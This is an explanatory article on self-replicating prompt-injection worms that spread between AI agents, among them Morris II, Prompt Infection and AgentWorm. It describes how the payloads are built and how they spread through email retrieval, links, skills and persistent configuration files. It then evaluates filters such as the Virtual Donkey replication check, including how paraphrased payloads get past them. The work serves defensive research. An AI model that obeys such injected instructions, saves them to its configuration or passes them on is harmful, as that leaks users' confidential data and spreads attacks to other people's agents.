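# Detecting self-replicating prompts with replication checks, tagging and guard models

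## How a prompt spreads between agents and where a filter can catch it

A self-replicating prompt is text that makes an AI system do what an attacker wants and copy the text into its own output. A second AI system that reads this output can then do the same, which spreads the prompt further. Computer worms spread between machines in a similar way, but a self-replicating prompt is written in ordinary language rather than code and can sit in an email or a shared document.

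*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces self-replicating prompts from Morris II, a 2024 attack on email assistants, to Prompt Infection, an attack from later that year in which cooperating models pass the instructions directly to one another. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had copied injected instructions into their own emails and files, though only in simulation (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). Several kinds of filter might stop the spread, each at a different stage of an infection.

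### Agents and the single stream of text

An agent is a language model that reads messages and files and acts through tools, such as a browser or an email account. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes AI tools that plan trips, help buy products, access a user's other apps and act on the user's behalf. Most of this work involves reading text that strangers wrote, which can contain malicious prompts.

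A language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the tokens before it. The developer's instructions and the outside document reach the model as one sequence. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p ‖ d), where F is the model, p is the prompt that describes the task, d is the outside data, and ‖ means "joined end to end". An attacker can put their own instructions into d.

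Prompt injection is text in outside content that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job description, and one candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model may follow that line even though the recruiter meant the CV as data.

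The same confusion once affected SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Attackers could type commands into web forms, and the database would run them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) recounts that engineers solved this by fixing the structure of the query before inserting the user's input, so that the database could never parse the input as a command. Getting better at recognizing suspicious input had not solved it. The fix depends on SQL's grammar separating commands from values, which English grammar does not do. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

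Sources disagree about whether prompt injection can be fully fixed. David C thinks it very possible that it never will be, and advises developers to reduce the risk and limit the damage. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* similarly concludes that machinery outside the model has to separate instructions from data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) leaves more room for a fix inside the model, by training it to respect labels such as "instruction" and "untrusted document", but warns that today's labels and delimiters form no hard security boundary. For now, a filter lowers the odds of an infection but can't rule it out.

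### What makes a prompt copy itself

An ordinary injection ends with the agent that reads it. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, described what an injection needs in order to travel further. They called their attack Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Its text has three working parts:

- j, text that wins the model's compliance (a "jailbreak")
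- r, an instruction to copy the text into the output
- m, a harmful task, such as collecting confidential details from other emails

Harmless text can stand before and after these parts. Write G for the model, and pre and suf for the harmless text at either end. The prompt replicates itself if

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₂

The formula means that when the model receives a text containing the three parts, its output contains the same three parts. The surrounding text can change completely and usually does, because each new email is about something else. The full formula has one more slot, for the data that the harmful task collects, and this data also changes along the way. The payload, the whole injected text that travels from agent to agent, must stay intact enough to work again. A hop is one transfer from an infected agent to the next.

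In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested whether the copying instruction matters by comparing attacks with and without self-replication. They used chains of agents in which the first read an email, a PDF or a web page and the others refined the result. When each agent received only part of the earlier conversation, the attack without replication had difficulty compromising more than two agents. The difference was smaller when all agents shared the complete message history, since every agent then read the original text anyway. In that setting, replication raised the success rate on GPT-4o by only about 14% for scams, malware and manipulated content. For data theft along longer chains, the attack without replication did slightly better, probably because copying the payload gave each agent one more thing to get wrong.

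Limiting what agents share helps only somewhat. The self-replicating version succeeded about 20% less often when agents shared partial histories instead of full ones, because the chain breaks if a single agent fails to pass the payload on.

Copies can also degrade, because models tend to paraphrase the text they handle. The attack in *AgentWorm* (2026) includes a step meant to limit this drift. Cohen and colleagues counted a replication only when the identical string appeared in the output. They regard their figures as a lower bound, since an altered copy may still work. Exact copies are convenient for a defender because a program can check whether the same passage appears in both the agent's input and its output.

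### One infection, from inbox to inbox

Morris II targets email assistants that use retrieval. These assistants store past messages in a database. When the user wants a new email, the assistant searches the database for related messages and adds them to the model's prompt as background. The search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about.

Suppose an attacker sends an infected email to Ana, whose assistant files it in the database. Nothing else happens until, some days later, Ana asks the assistant to draft a message to Ben and the search returns the infected email among several harmless ones. The model reads them all and follows the injected instructions, so its draft contains a normal message, confidential details from Ana's other emails and a new copy of the payload. Ana sends it, Ben's assistant files it, and the cycle can start again the next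 time his assistant retrieves it. The infection can also spread through a reply if Ben writes to Ana first and her assistant retrieves the infected email while drafting an answer.

The attacker takes no part after the first email. Morris II doesn't control who receives the drafts, because the email program sets the address. The stolen details go to Ana's correspondents rather than back to the attacker, so the harm is that her correspondents see them. Ana could also notice the attack, because the payload and the stolen data are visible in the draft, as Cohen and colleagues concede. They add that an attacker can hide the instructions from the user, but the stolen data would still show. A user who reads every draft before sending it is a decent filter, but people use these assistants partly to avoid that reading.

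Self-replicating prompts can spread through documents as well as email. Willison (2026) described a variant by Håkon Måløy that works through Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft Word. When someone uses an infected document as source material, Copilot may copy the hidden instructions into the new document, which can then infect others even after the original is gone.

Cohen and colleagues measured how often the cycle completes, using real emails from the public archive of the energy company Enron. They took 100 emails from each of 20 employees' mailboxes and ran most of the tests on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. For the cycle to complete, the search has to return the infected email and the model has to follow the instructions in it.

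Retrieval was the less reliable of the two. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, a setting that favors the attacker, the search returned the infected email between 19.5% and 77.1% of the time, depending on the harmless text at the top of the email. The rate also varied considerably with the embedding model. In a separate test, the assistant retrieved 20 emails at a time. The full sequence of retrieval, copying and data theft succeeded in about 20% of cases when the assistant wrote a reply or expanded a draft, and less often when it had only a subject line. The paper translates the 20% into one new infection for every five emails, but that is an average. If the emails are independent, the chance that at least one of five carries the payload is about 67%.

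Lee and Tiwari found the same bottleneck in simulated towns of agents, where a payload died out if no agent retrieved it. The agents met in random pairs, talked, and drew on three stored memories at a time. When the payload also raised the importance score that the memory system gave it, it infected all 10 agents of the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average, and all 20 agents of the next smallest by turn 6.3. Without that manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

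Once retrieved, the prompt can survive many hops. To test this, Cohen and colleagues arranged the 20 employees in 50 random orders and passed the infected email along each chain, feeding every generated message to the next assistant. Copying and data theft together succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the 11th hop, whether the model read 10 emails at once or 100. The rate declined from the 12th hop, which they attributed to randomness in the model's output, and by the 20th it was between 40% and 80%, depending on the size of the context. It also varied by model. With 10 emails of context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped to 64% by the 20th hop.

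In the chain test, the researchers put the infected email into the context at every step, so the 90% survival figure applies only when the email is retrieved. In a real outbreak, the search engine would have to retrieve it again at each hop. The models also date from 2024, so the figure may not hold for newer ones. Still, the text did not degrade on its own within ten hops, so defenders cannot count on copying errors to end an outbreak.

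### Three places for a filter

A defender can intervene in the infection at three points: before the agent reads a message, while the system presents the message to the agent, and after the agent has written something.

A guard model, which is a separate model that classifies messages as safe or malicious, can check each message before the agent reads it. If it catches the payload, the agent never reads it. Filtering this early is useful because, as *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* observes, reading can be more dangerous than writing in systems built on language models, which reverses the usual assumption in computer security. However, each message requires an extra model run, and Cohen and colleagues object to the cost and delay. They also discuss cheaper filters, such as storing only mail from known senders. That rule may keep out the attacker's first email, but from the second hop on, a self-replicating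 prompt arrives from a colleague, who is a known sender, so the rule lets it through.

At the second point, the payload reaches the agent, but the system changes how the payload looks. Tagging labels a message with its author or origin so that an agent can tell another agent's output from its user's request. Marking alters untrusted text throughout, for example by putting a special symbol between the words. Both require few resources. David C cites work at Microsoft in which marking made injection harder. But the model still reads the whole payload, and the defense works only if the model takes the label into account. The survey of vulnerabilities describes the challenge as making labels effective "rather than merely decorative".

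After an agent writes its output, a replication check compares that output with what the agent has just read and flags it if the two are too similar. Virtual Donkey, which Cohen and colleagues built against Morris II, is a check of this kind. It looks for copying, so it doesn't need to know what an attack looks like. However, it may also flag legitimate emails that quote or forward a message. The check also runs only after the model has followed the prompt's instructions. This is tolerable for an assistant that only writes drafts, because the draft can wait in the outbox. An agent with more tools may already have deleted files or sent data elsewhere, so the check would stop the prompt from spreading but miss the harmful task.

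### Putting numbers on a filter

A filter tested on 100 malicious and 900 harmless messages might flag 90 of the malicious messages and 9 of the harmless ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of malicious messages it flags, would be 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, would be 9 out of 900, or 1%.

A 1% false alarm rate is a bigger problem in real mailboxes than in test sets, because real mailboxes contain far fewer attacks. With one malicious message among 10,000 harmless ones, the same filter would raise about 100 false alarms and catch at most one attack, so most users would switch it off within a week.

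The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In the example, 10 of the 100 malicious messages get past the filter. If the agent obeys 4 of them, the attack success rate is 4%. The rate therefore reflects both the filter and the model's own resistance. It also depends on what counts as the goal. A payload can spread without doing its harmful task, or do the task without spreading, so studies that define success differently can report quite different rates for the same attack.

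In OpenAI's figures from August 2026, injections hidden in emails, files and other outside material succeeded in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts on the three GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that these rates are not the chance that a company suffers a breach. An attacker can try more than once, and at 3.77% per attempt, fifty independent attempts would give about an 85% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a low rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

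All of these measures depend on whether the attacks were written to beat the defense. A static test uses attacks written without regard to the defense. An adaptive attacker knows the defense, or probes it, and revises the attack to get past it. A filter that blocks one well-known attack phrase would score perfectly on a static test full of that phrase. David C warns against this kind of blocklist because there are endless ways to reword an attack.

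OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) shows how much attack success rates can depend on the attacker. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. It found a working injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers targeting the same model.

An attacker who rewords a self-replicating prompt to evade a filter must also ensure that it still makes the next agent copy it. With Morris II, the attacker also has to do the rewording before release, because they have no further involvement after the first email. Refining an attack in advance can still work. OpenAI had GPT-Red refine its attacks on a simulated copy of an office vending machine run by an AI agent. GPT-Red then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals.

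## Virtual Donkey, a check that compares an email assistant's output with its input

Cohen and colleagues built Virtual Donkey, their replication check against Morris II, as a small program inside the email application. The name comes from the Concrete Donkey, a weapon in the video game *Worms* that kills worms hiding deep underground.

Virtual Donkey was chosen over two other kinds of filter. A limit on email length would stop long jailbreaks, but it would also flag long harmless emails, and attackers could evade it with shorter prompts. A detector for known jailbreak patterns would miss new ones. Comparing a draft with its sources avoids these problems in principle, and it needs no second model run.

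### The algorithm

1. The assistant retrieves related emails (ten in the main test) and the model writes a draft from them.
2. The program scores the draft against each email on three measures of overlap: BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L.
3. It keeps the highest score on each measure, which leaves three numbers.
4. A small classifier turns these numbers into a probability that the draft contains a self-replicating prompt.
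5. If the probability reaches a threshold, the application warns the user, who decides whether to send the draft.

Step 3 matters because only one of the ten emails contains the payload, and averaging over all ten would dilute that email's scores. The three highest scores can come from different emails.

Researchers developed these measures to grade machine translations and summaries against human ones. Here the retrieved email replaces the human text. For example, an email might read "The meeting moves to Tuesday at noon", which has seven words. One draft copies it and adds two words: "Please note the meeting moves to Tuesday at noon". Another draft paraphrases it: "We now meet at midday on Tuesday".

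ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The copy contains all seven words in order, so it scores 2 × 7 / (7 + 9) = 0.875. The paraphrase shares only "at" and "Tuesday", in the opposite order, so the longest common subsequence is one word and the score is 2 × 1 / (7 + 7), or about 0.14.

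BLEU calculates the share of the draft's single words that also occur in the email, and the same share for runs of two, three and four words. It then takes the fourth root of the product of these four shares, and lowers the score if the draft is shorter than the email. For the copy, the shares are 7/9, 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6, which gives about 0.73. The paraphrase has no two-word run in common with the email, so its BLEU score is zero.

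METEOR matches single words, and also counts words with the same stem ("meet" and "meeting") and synonyms ("midday" and "noon") as matches. It combines the share of the email that recurs in the draft with the share of the draft that comes from the email, giving much more weight to the first. A penalty lowers the score when the matches are scattered. With the usual settings, the copy scores 0.97 and the paraphrase 0.45.

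| Draft | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with two extra words | 0.73 | 0.875 | 0.97 |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

METEOR's weighting suits this check. Suppose a 210-word email contains a 150-word payload, and the model writes a 400-word draft that includes the whole payload along with a normal reply and some stolen data. If nothing else matches, ROUGE-L gives this draft about 0.49 because the extra text lowers the score. METEOR gives it about 0.65 because it puts more weight on how much of the email reappears.

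### From three scores to a warning

Cohen and colleagues tried three simple classifiers. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the scores and converts it into a probability. Gaussian naive Bayes estimates how likely each score would be in a harmless draft and in an infected one, then multiplies the likelihoods for each case. A decision stump compares a single score with a single cutoff.

They later published a version of the check under the name DonkeyRail, with its code. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, reconstructed the classifiers from that code and printed the weights of the logistic regression. Rounded, they are

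z = −7.57 + 8.43 × BLEU − 3.16 × ROUGE-L + 18.38 × METEOR

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which exceeds 0.5 when z is above zero. METEOR has the most influence on the result. ROUGE-L has a minus sign, even though more copying should raise suspicion, because the three measures overlap heavily and the regression uses one to correct the others.

The DonkeyRail code reduces words to their stems before it computes ROUGE-L, which raises the score of the paraphrased meeting notice to 0.29. The formula then gives the paraphrase a probability of about 0.45, just under the default threshold of 0.5, and gives the copy more than 0.99999. A seven-word sentence is a poor substitute for an email, but the example shows how strongly the classifier responds to copying. The classifier has no input for the meaning of the copied words, so a colleague's meeting notice can score as high as a worm.

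### The test on Enron emails

For the main test, Cohen and colleagues drew 100 employees from the Enron archive and gave each a database of 50 received and 50 sent emails. The model answered each employee's 50 received emails using ten retrieved emails as background, which produced 5,000 harmless drafts. They then repeated the run with nine retrieved emails and one infected email, and labeled those 5,000 drafts as worms. They trained the classifiers on 70% of the 10,000 drafts and tested them on the remaining 30%.

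The scores of harmless and infected drafts overlapped for only 3% of the data on METEOR, 8% on BLEU and 14% on ROUGE-L. With all three measures, logistic regression caught every worm in the test at a false-positive rate of 0.015.

The 0.015 comes from a threshold that they adjusted until it caught every worm. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier also caught every worm but flagged 0.028 of the harmless drafts. The paper describes a training set and a test set but no separate set for choosing thresholds, so they seem to have chosen the better threshold using the test drafts. A defender can't tune the threshold this way for a new mailbox, because nobody has labeled its worms in advance.

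METEOR alone did slightly better than the three measures combined, catching every worm at a false-positive rate of 0.012 instead of 0.015. That difference is only four or five emails in a test of this size, but the other two measures don't seem to add much. ROUGE-L alone caught every worm only at a false-positive rate of 0.131.

In the paper, the decision stump appears to flag half of all harmless drafts at the default threshold, probably because of a measurement error. Xiao found the likely cause in the DonkeyRail code, which estimated the rate by drawing a straight line between the nearest thresholds for which it had results, instead of counting the drafts above the threshold. A stump has only two possible outputs, so the line ran from a false-alarm rate near 0 to a rate of 1, and its middle fell near 0.5. For the stump that used BLEU, direct counting gave 23 false alarms in 1,500 drafts,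 or 0.015. For the logistic regression with all three measures, it lowered the rate only from 0.022 to 0.019.

A more serious limit is that all the infected drafts in the training set came from the attack text of a single worm. Xiao found the same fixed phrase in all 4,981 infected drafts in the public training file. The classifier therefore learned to separate ordinary replies from replies that repeat one particular block of text.

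### New worms and a new mailbox

Cohen and colleagues call the check robust against worms unlike the one it was trained on, and they ran five further tests to support this. Each used 3,000 drafts, half of them infected. Three tests each gave the worm a new harmful task: adding a phishing link, advertising a supermarket, or making the assistant write like a cowboy. The fourth replaced the jailbreak with wordings drawn from 20 published jailbreaks. The fifth used the original worm with emails that the US State Department released from Hillary Clinton's private server.

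They based the claim of robustness mostly on the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen infected draft scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC was 0.99 or higher for the new tasks, 0.96 to 1.0 for the new jailbreaks, and 0.79 to 0.97 for the Clinton emails, depending on the measures used. An application also has to pick a threshold, and the appendix gives the resulting rates.

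| Test | True-positive rate, default threshold | False-positive rate, default threshold | False-positive rate when catching every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, original worm | 1.000 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| Cowboy task | 1.000 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Phishing task | 0.993 | 0.013 | 0.822 |
| Spam task | 0.999 | 0.016 | 0.877 |
| Unseen jailbreaks | 0.988 | 0.026 | 0.486 |
| Clinton emails | 0.936 | 0.123 | 0.864 |

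The last column is a harsh measure, and the results on it look very bad for four of the six tests. In the spam test, the default threshold missed about one worm in a thousand, which is one or two drafts. Lowering the threshold enough to catch those too made the check flag 88% of harmless drafts, which would be impractical. At the default threshold, the check does well on new tasks and new jailbreaks, so the claim of robustness holds up fairly well there.

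The promise of catching every worm with few false alarms does not carry over. Cohen and colleagues argue that it takes a true-positive rate of 1.0 to halt the spread, but they reached that rate with few false alarms only on the original worm and the cowboy task.

The check performed poorly on the Clinton emails even at the default threshold. It missed 6.4% of the worms and flagged about one in eight harmless drafts, even though it had been trained on the same worm. The paper doesn't explain why. The test also stored all 1,500 emails in a single database instead of 30 personal ones, so the cause could be the writing style, the retrieval or both. This is probably the most relevant test in the paper for a company that wants to install such a check, because the company's emails will also differ from Enron's.

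The new tasks were also a mild challenge. All three prompts kept nearly the same role-play opening and the same instruction to copy a marked block of text. Only the task changed, which should have little effect on a check for copying.

### One worm in ten thousand emails

Cohen and colleagues translate a false-positive rate of 0.015 into one false warning for about every 66 emails the assistant writes. Half the drafts in the test were infected, so more than 98% of the warnings were correct.

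With one worm in 10,000 emails, roughly the ratio in the earlier example of a filter, the expected number of false alarms is

9,999 × 0.015 ≈ 150

So the user gets about 150 false warnings for each real one, and fewer than 1% of warnings are correct. There are 280 false warnings for each real one at the default threshold, which has a rate of 0.028, and about 1,230 at the rate from the Clinton emails.

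Someone who sends 30 assistant-written emails a day would see a false warning roughly every other working day, and a real one after about sixteen months. By then most people would have stopped reading the warnings. This matters a lot for Virtual Donkey because its last step relies on the user to look at the draft and make the decision.

For half of the warnings to be correct at one worm in 10,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0001. The published tests were too small to confirm a rate that low. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, a check that raised no false alarms on 1,500 harmless drafts could still have a true rate as high as 0.002, which would mean 20 false alarms per worm.

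A larger share of warnings is correct during an outbreak. At a false-positive rate of 0.015, half of them are correct once about one email in 68 is infected. But warnings that become believable only then come too late for the people whose confidential details have already been sent out.

### Harmless copying

The 0.015 rate also depends on what kind of email counts as harmless. Every harmless draft in the Enron test was a reply that the model wrote from scratch, with other emails as background, and such replies rarely repeat long passages.

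However, a lot of office work involves copying. People forward messages, quote a paragraph before answering it, and send the same template to many customers. Programming involves even more. If an assistant changes one line in a 200-line file and writes out the result, 199 lines match the input exactly, so a check that flags text for resembling its source would flag the file.

Xiao measured the problem on DonkeyRail's classifier. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, each wrote 192 replies to legitimate requests. Equal numbers of requests asked the model to acknowledge a message, quote it word for word, paraphrase it, or reuse it as a template. The source messages were harmless, and the user had explicitly asked for any copying.

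| Task (48 replies per model) | False alarms, Luna | False alarms, Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 2 | 2 |
| Quotation | 37 | 48 |
| Template reuse | 31 | 48 |

Overall, the classifier flagged 36% of Luna's replies and 51% of Sol's. Luna's rate was lower only because it often left out part of the text it was supposed to copy. The classifier flagged every quotation and template reply that contained the complete source, 30 from Luna and 93 from Sol. If the application had blocked every flagged draft, Luna would have finished 90 tasks correctly instead of 122, and Sol only 93 instead of 188.

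Half of these requests were designed to require heavy copying, so the overall rates are a poor guide to an ordinary inbox. The rates for each task are more useful, because an assistant that only writes acknowledgments would almost never trigger DonkeyRail, while one that fills in templates all day would trigger it constantly.

In an earlier run of the experiment, Xiao tried to reduce false alarms by removing marked quotations and similar blocks before computing the scores. The number of false alarms stayed at 128 out of 192, and the number of spreading prompts that the classifier caught fell from seven to zero because the payloads were inside the removed blocks.

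Raising the threshold did not help either. Xiao set it so that at most 3 of 192 legitimate replies would trigger an alarm, then tested it on reworded requests and on source messages in new formats. The check still flagged 15 of Luna's 192 legitimate replies and 69 of Sol's, and it caught almost none of the prompts that spread.

Adjusting the overlap scores also cannot help when the right verdict depends on permissions that the text doesn't show. For example, a user may be allowed to send a client's contact details to one colleague but not to another. Xiao built 64 pairs of cases in which the request, the retrieved text and the reply were identical, and only the company's permission differed. Any fixed filter that reads only the text must give both cases in a pair the same verdict, so it gets exactly half of the cases right. A filter that could check the permission got all 128 right. The pairs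 are artificial, but real permissions often work like this.

### Payloads that spread without close copying

False alarms would be easier to accept if the check reliably caught worms. To test whether it did, Xiao needed a definition of spreading that did not rely on copied words. The experiment used a harmless instruction that asks an email assistant to do a small sum with the current support ticket's number and pass the instruction on. Each assistant in a chain of three received a new ticket number. Xiao counted the first assistant's output as spreading only if both later assistants did the sum correctly with their own numbers, which they could not do by copying an earlier answer.

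Xiao wrote the instruction in 72 versions, which differed in framing, wording and format. Sol never passed on a working instruction. Luna passed one on in 19 of the 72 chains, and the classifier caught 11 of those 19 at the default threshold. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share caught is wide, from 35% to 77%. At the stricter threshold, which Xiao had set to reduce false alarms, the classifier caught one.

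In one of the missed cases, the classifier gave the first assistant's output a probability of 0.013, well within the range for ordinary replies. Both later assistants followed the instruction.

A replication check compares each draft with its own source, not with a list of known worms, so rewording a payload before release doesn't get it past the check. If the assistant copies the reworded payload exactly, the score is still high. The check misses a payload only if the text changes between what the assistant reads and what it writes, and the instruction still works. Models often paraphrase unprompted, and some of those paraphrases evidently leave the instruction intact.

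Across two runs of the experiment, Xiao found that the score separated spreading outputs from legitimate replies barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.527. It did better among outputs from the attack, ranking those that spread above those that did not with an AUC of 0.76. Spreading outputs tend to share more text with their source than failed ones, but legitimate quotations and templates share even more.

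Xiao attributes the classifier's poor performance here, despite an AUC of 0.998 on its own test data, to the labels. In that test data, the "infected" label coincided exactly with the presence of one fixed phrase, which none of Luna's spreading outputs contained. A small construction shows that a classifier can predict the phrase perfectly and have any level of skill at predicting the spread.

Give every draft a score S, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Say that a draft contains the phrase exactly when S is above 1/2. The score then separates drafts with and without the phrase perfectly, so its AUC for the phrase is 1. Now suppose that "contains the phrase" and "spreads" agree with probability a, regardless of the exact score. Pick one draft that spreads and one that doesn't. The first lies in the upper half with probability a, and the second lies in the lower half with probability a. If both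 happen, the spreading draft has the higher score. If both drafts fall in the same half, each is equally likely to have the higher score. The AUC for spreading is therefore

a² + ½ a(1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)a = a

The perfect result for the phrase can't be used to estimate *a*, which could have any value. The Enron result therefore can't replace a test on worms that spread in other ways, though it may still be accurate for Morris II, which copies its text word for word.

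Xiao's experiment has its own limits. Every version shared one core instruction, the payload did a sum instead of stealing data, and each output went directly to the next assistant without retrieval. Two further hops are also far fewer than an outbreak would involve. But a working instruction can reach the next mailbox through a single missed draft, and the classifier missed eight of 19.

### Attackers who know about the check

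Cohen and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks and say that Virtual Donkey might be vulnerable to them. They therefore describe it as a mitigation that makes attacks harder, not as a way to prevent them. They argue that it is still worth using because attackers faced no other barrier to a working worm at the time, so even an imperfect filter would reduce the risk from Morris II.

That argument is reasonable for a worm that depends on exact copies. But it assumes that evading the check makes the attack less reliable, because a payload that changes at every hop is more likely to break. Xiao's results give some reason to doubt how much reliability the attacker loses. In the earlier run, Luna never passed on a working instruction when the starting text had its original wording, but did so for 6 of the 12 paraphrased versions. Twelve cases per version is very few, and some of the paraphrased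 instructions may simply have been clearer.

Xiao fixed the versions in advance without using the classifier's scores, so this was also a static test. An attacker who ran the public code could see which payloads score low before releasing one. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Xiao measured how much this would help an attacker evade the classifier.

### Later checks

For DonkeyRail, Cohen and colleagues report a true-positive rate of 1.0 at a false-positive rate of 0.017, and a delay of 7.6 to 38.3 milliseconds depending on how many emails the assistant retrieves. The delay is a strength, since no user would notice it. The false-positive rate is slightly worse than the earlier version's, and if one email in 10,000 carried a worm, there would be about 170 false alarms per worm. They again call the check robust against unseen jailbreaks and new harmful tasks. The summary of the earlier version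 also listed a different email dataset, which the DonkeyRail summary omits.

With newer worms, it is also unclear which input to compare the output with. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack on personal assistants that keep a memory between sessions. An assistant reads an infected file and stores the attacker's instructions in its memory. Days later, it writes them into an unrelated file for someone else. By then the original file may no longer be in the model's input, so a replication check would have to compare the new file with the assistant's memory, where the instructions may already be reworded.

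In the main version of this attack, the assistant also sends each new file to the attacker's server, which inserts a clean copy of the payload, so the assistant has to carry only a short instruction from one file to the next. Averaged over four models, infected assistants repeated that instruction word for word in 55% of the files they wrote, and the attacker's goal appeared in 69%. For two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6, the rates were about half as high. A check for exact copies of the instruction would therefore miss many files that still carried the goal, unless it ran again after each file came back from the server.

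*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a classifier that checks, before the assistant saves something to memory, whether an instruction seems to come from someone other than the user. It doesn't measure copying. The classifier flagged every infected memory from the main version of the attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless memories that were phrased like instructions. That is a false-positive rate of 17%, although with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%. The attack had been tuned to spread between assistants without this filter, so the perfect detection rate comes from a static test, in which the attack wasn't adapted to the defense. The paper also suggests asking the user to confirm before an assistant uploads a file to a new address, which would cut off the attacker's server however the instruction was worded.

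## AgentWorm, and spread through links, skills and configuration files

Morris II copies its whole payload into each new email, so a replication check can look for the copied text. *AgentWorm* tested a worm that can also spread by sending a link or recommending an add-on. Infected agents keep the payload in their own configuration files, so they stay infected after a restart.

The target was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. It can run commands, browse the web, edit files and send messages through more than 50 chat platforms. The project's usage data showed more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026.

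### Configuration files and skills

A language model retains nothing between sessions, so an agent keeps its standing instructions in files. In OpenClaw, the main one is a text file called AGENTS.md. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the software loads this file at the start of every session, along with SOUL.md, which sets the agent's persona and boundaries. Both are persistent configuration files, meaning that they stay on disk and their contents shape every later session.

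The agent can edit these files itself. This lets a user tell it to answer in French from now on, but it also lets a stranger change the agent's standing instructions by persuading it to add a few lines. The version of OpenClaw in the experiment did not check who had written each line.

A skill is a package of instructions for one kind of task, such as filing an expense claim. Nous Research's *Skills System*, which documents a similar agent called Hermes, describes skills as documents that the agent loads when it needs them. A skill can include scripts, but much of it is ordinary prose. People install skills from online marketplaces such as OpenClaw's ClawHub. The agent follows an installed skill's instructions with whatever access it already has.

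### The experiment

*AgentWorm* counted an infection as successful only if the target agent saved the payload in AGENTS.md, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and passed the infection on when it later received an ordinary message in a new chat.

The worm could reach its target in three ways:

- **Web link:** The infected agent shares a link, and the target opens the page and saves the instructions it finds there.
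- **Skill:** The infected agent recommends a skill whose setup instructions add the payload to AGENTS.md.
- **Direct text:** The infected agent sends the payload itself in a chat message and asks the target to save it.

The researchers combined each route with three harmful tasks, which were collecting details about the host computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further instructions from the attacker's server. They ran each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. In each trial, they infected the first agent by hand and then let the agents act on their own. The infected agent could talk to its target for up to eight turns, and could start over twice if that failed.

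The worm succeeded in 63% of trials overall. The rate was 84% on Minimax-M2.5, 78% on DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% on both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 40% on Kimi-K2.5. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the first attempt worked in 54% of trials, and retries added another 24 percentage points.

The paper's results don't really support its conclusion that the harmful task makes no difference to the worm's success. On GLM-5, direct text succeeded in 62% of trials when the task was to collect details about the computer, but in only 16% when it was to fetch further orders.

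No agent removed the payload after saving it. In a separate test of 90 infected agents, all 90 still had the payload in AGENTS.md after five restarts.

The test conditions favored the worm. The agents used OpenClaw's default settings and talked over a simulated chat channel with no other traffic and no people to notice anything odd. The models date from early 2026 or before, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The 63% figure is therefore a poor predictor of how the worm would spread in a busy office chat, but it is good evidence that the whole cycle works on real agent software.

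### Why copied text degrades and a link does not

To see how far the worm could spread, the researchers started 30 chains of agents for each route and followed each for up to five hops.

| Route | What the infected agent sends | Successful infections, all five models | Success per hop | Mean chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web link | An address | 51% | 0.86 | 4.1 |
| Skill | A recommendation | 82% | 0.96 | 4.8 |
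| Direct text | The payload | 55% | 0.74 | 3.0 |

The skill route's average of 4.8 is close to the maximum of five, so it's unclear from this test how much further those chains would have run. The researchers had also installed the skill packages beforehand, so this route seems to have skipped the malware scan that new skills go through on ClawHub, which may have inflated its results.

Direct text was the only route that spread much less reliably in chains than in single infections. The chain test seems to have used Minimax-M2.5, the experiment's default model. In single infections on that model, direct text was the most effective route, with targets saving the payload every time and passing it on in 99% of trials. In chains, its success rate fell to 74% per hop. Links went from 87% of targets passing the infection on to 86% per hop, and skills from 97% to 96%.

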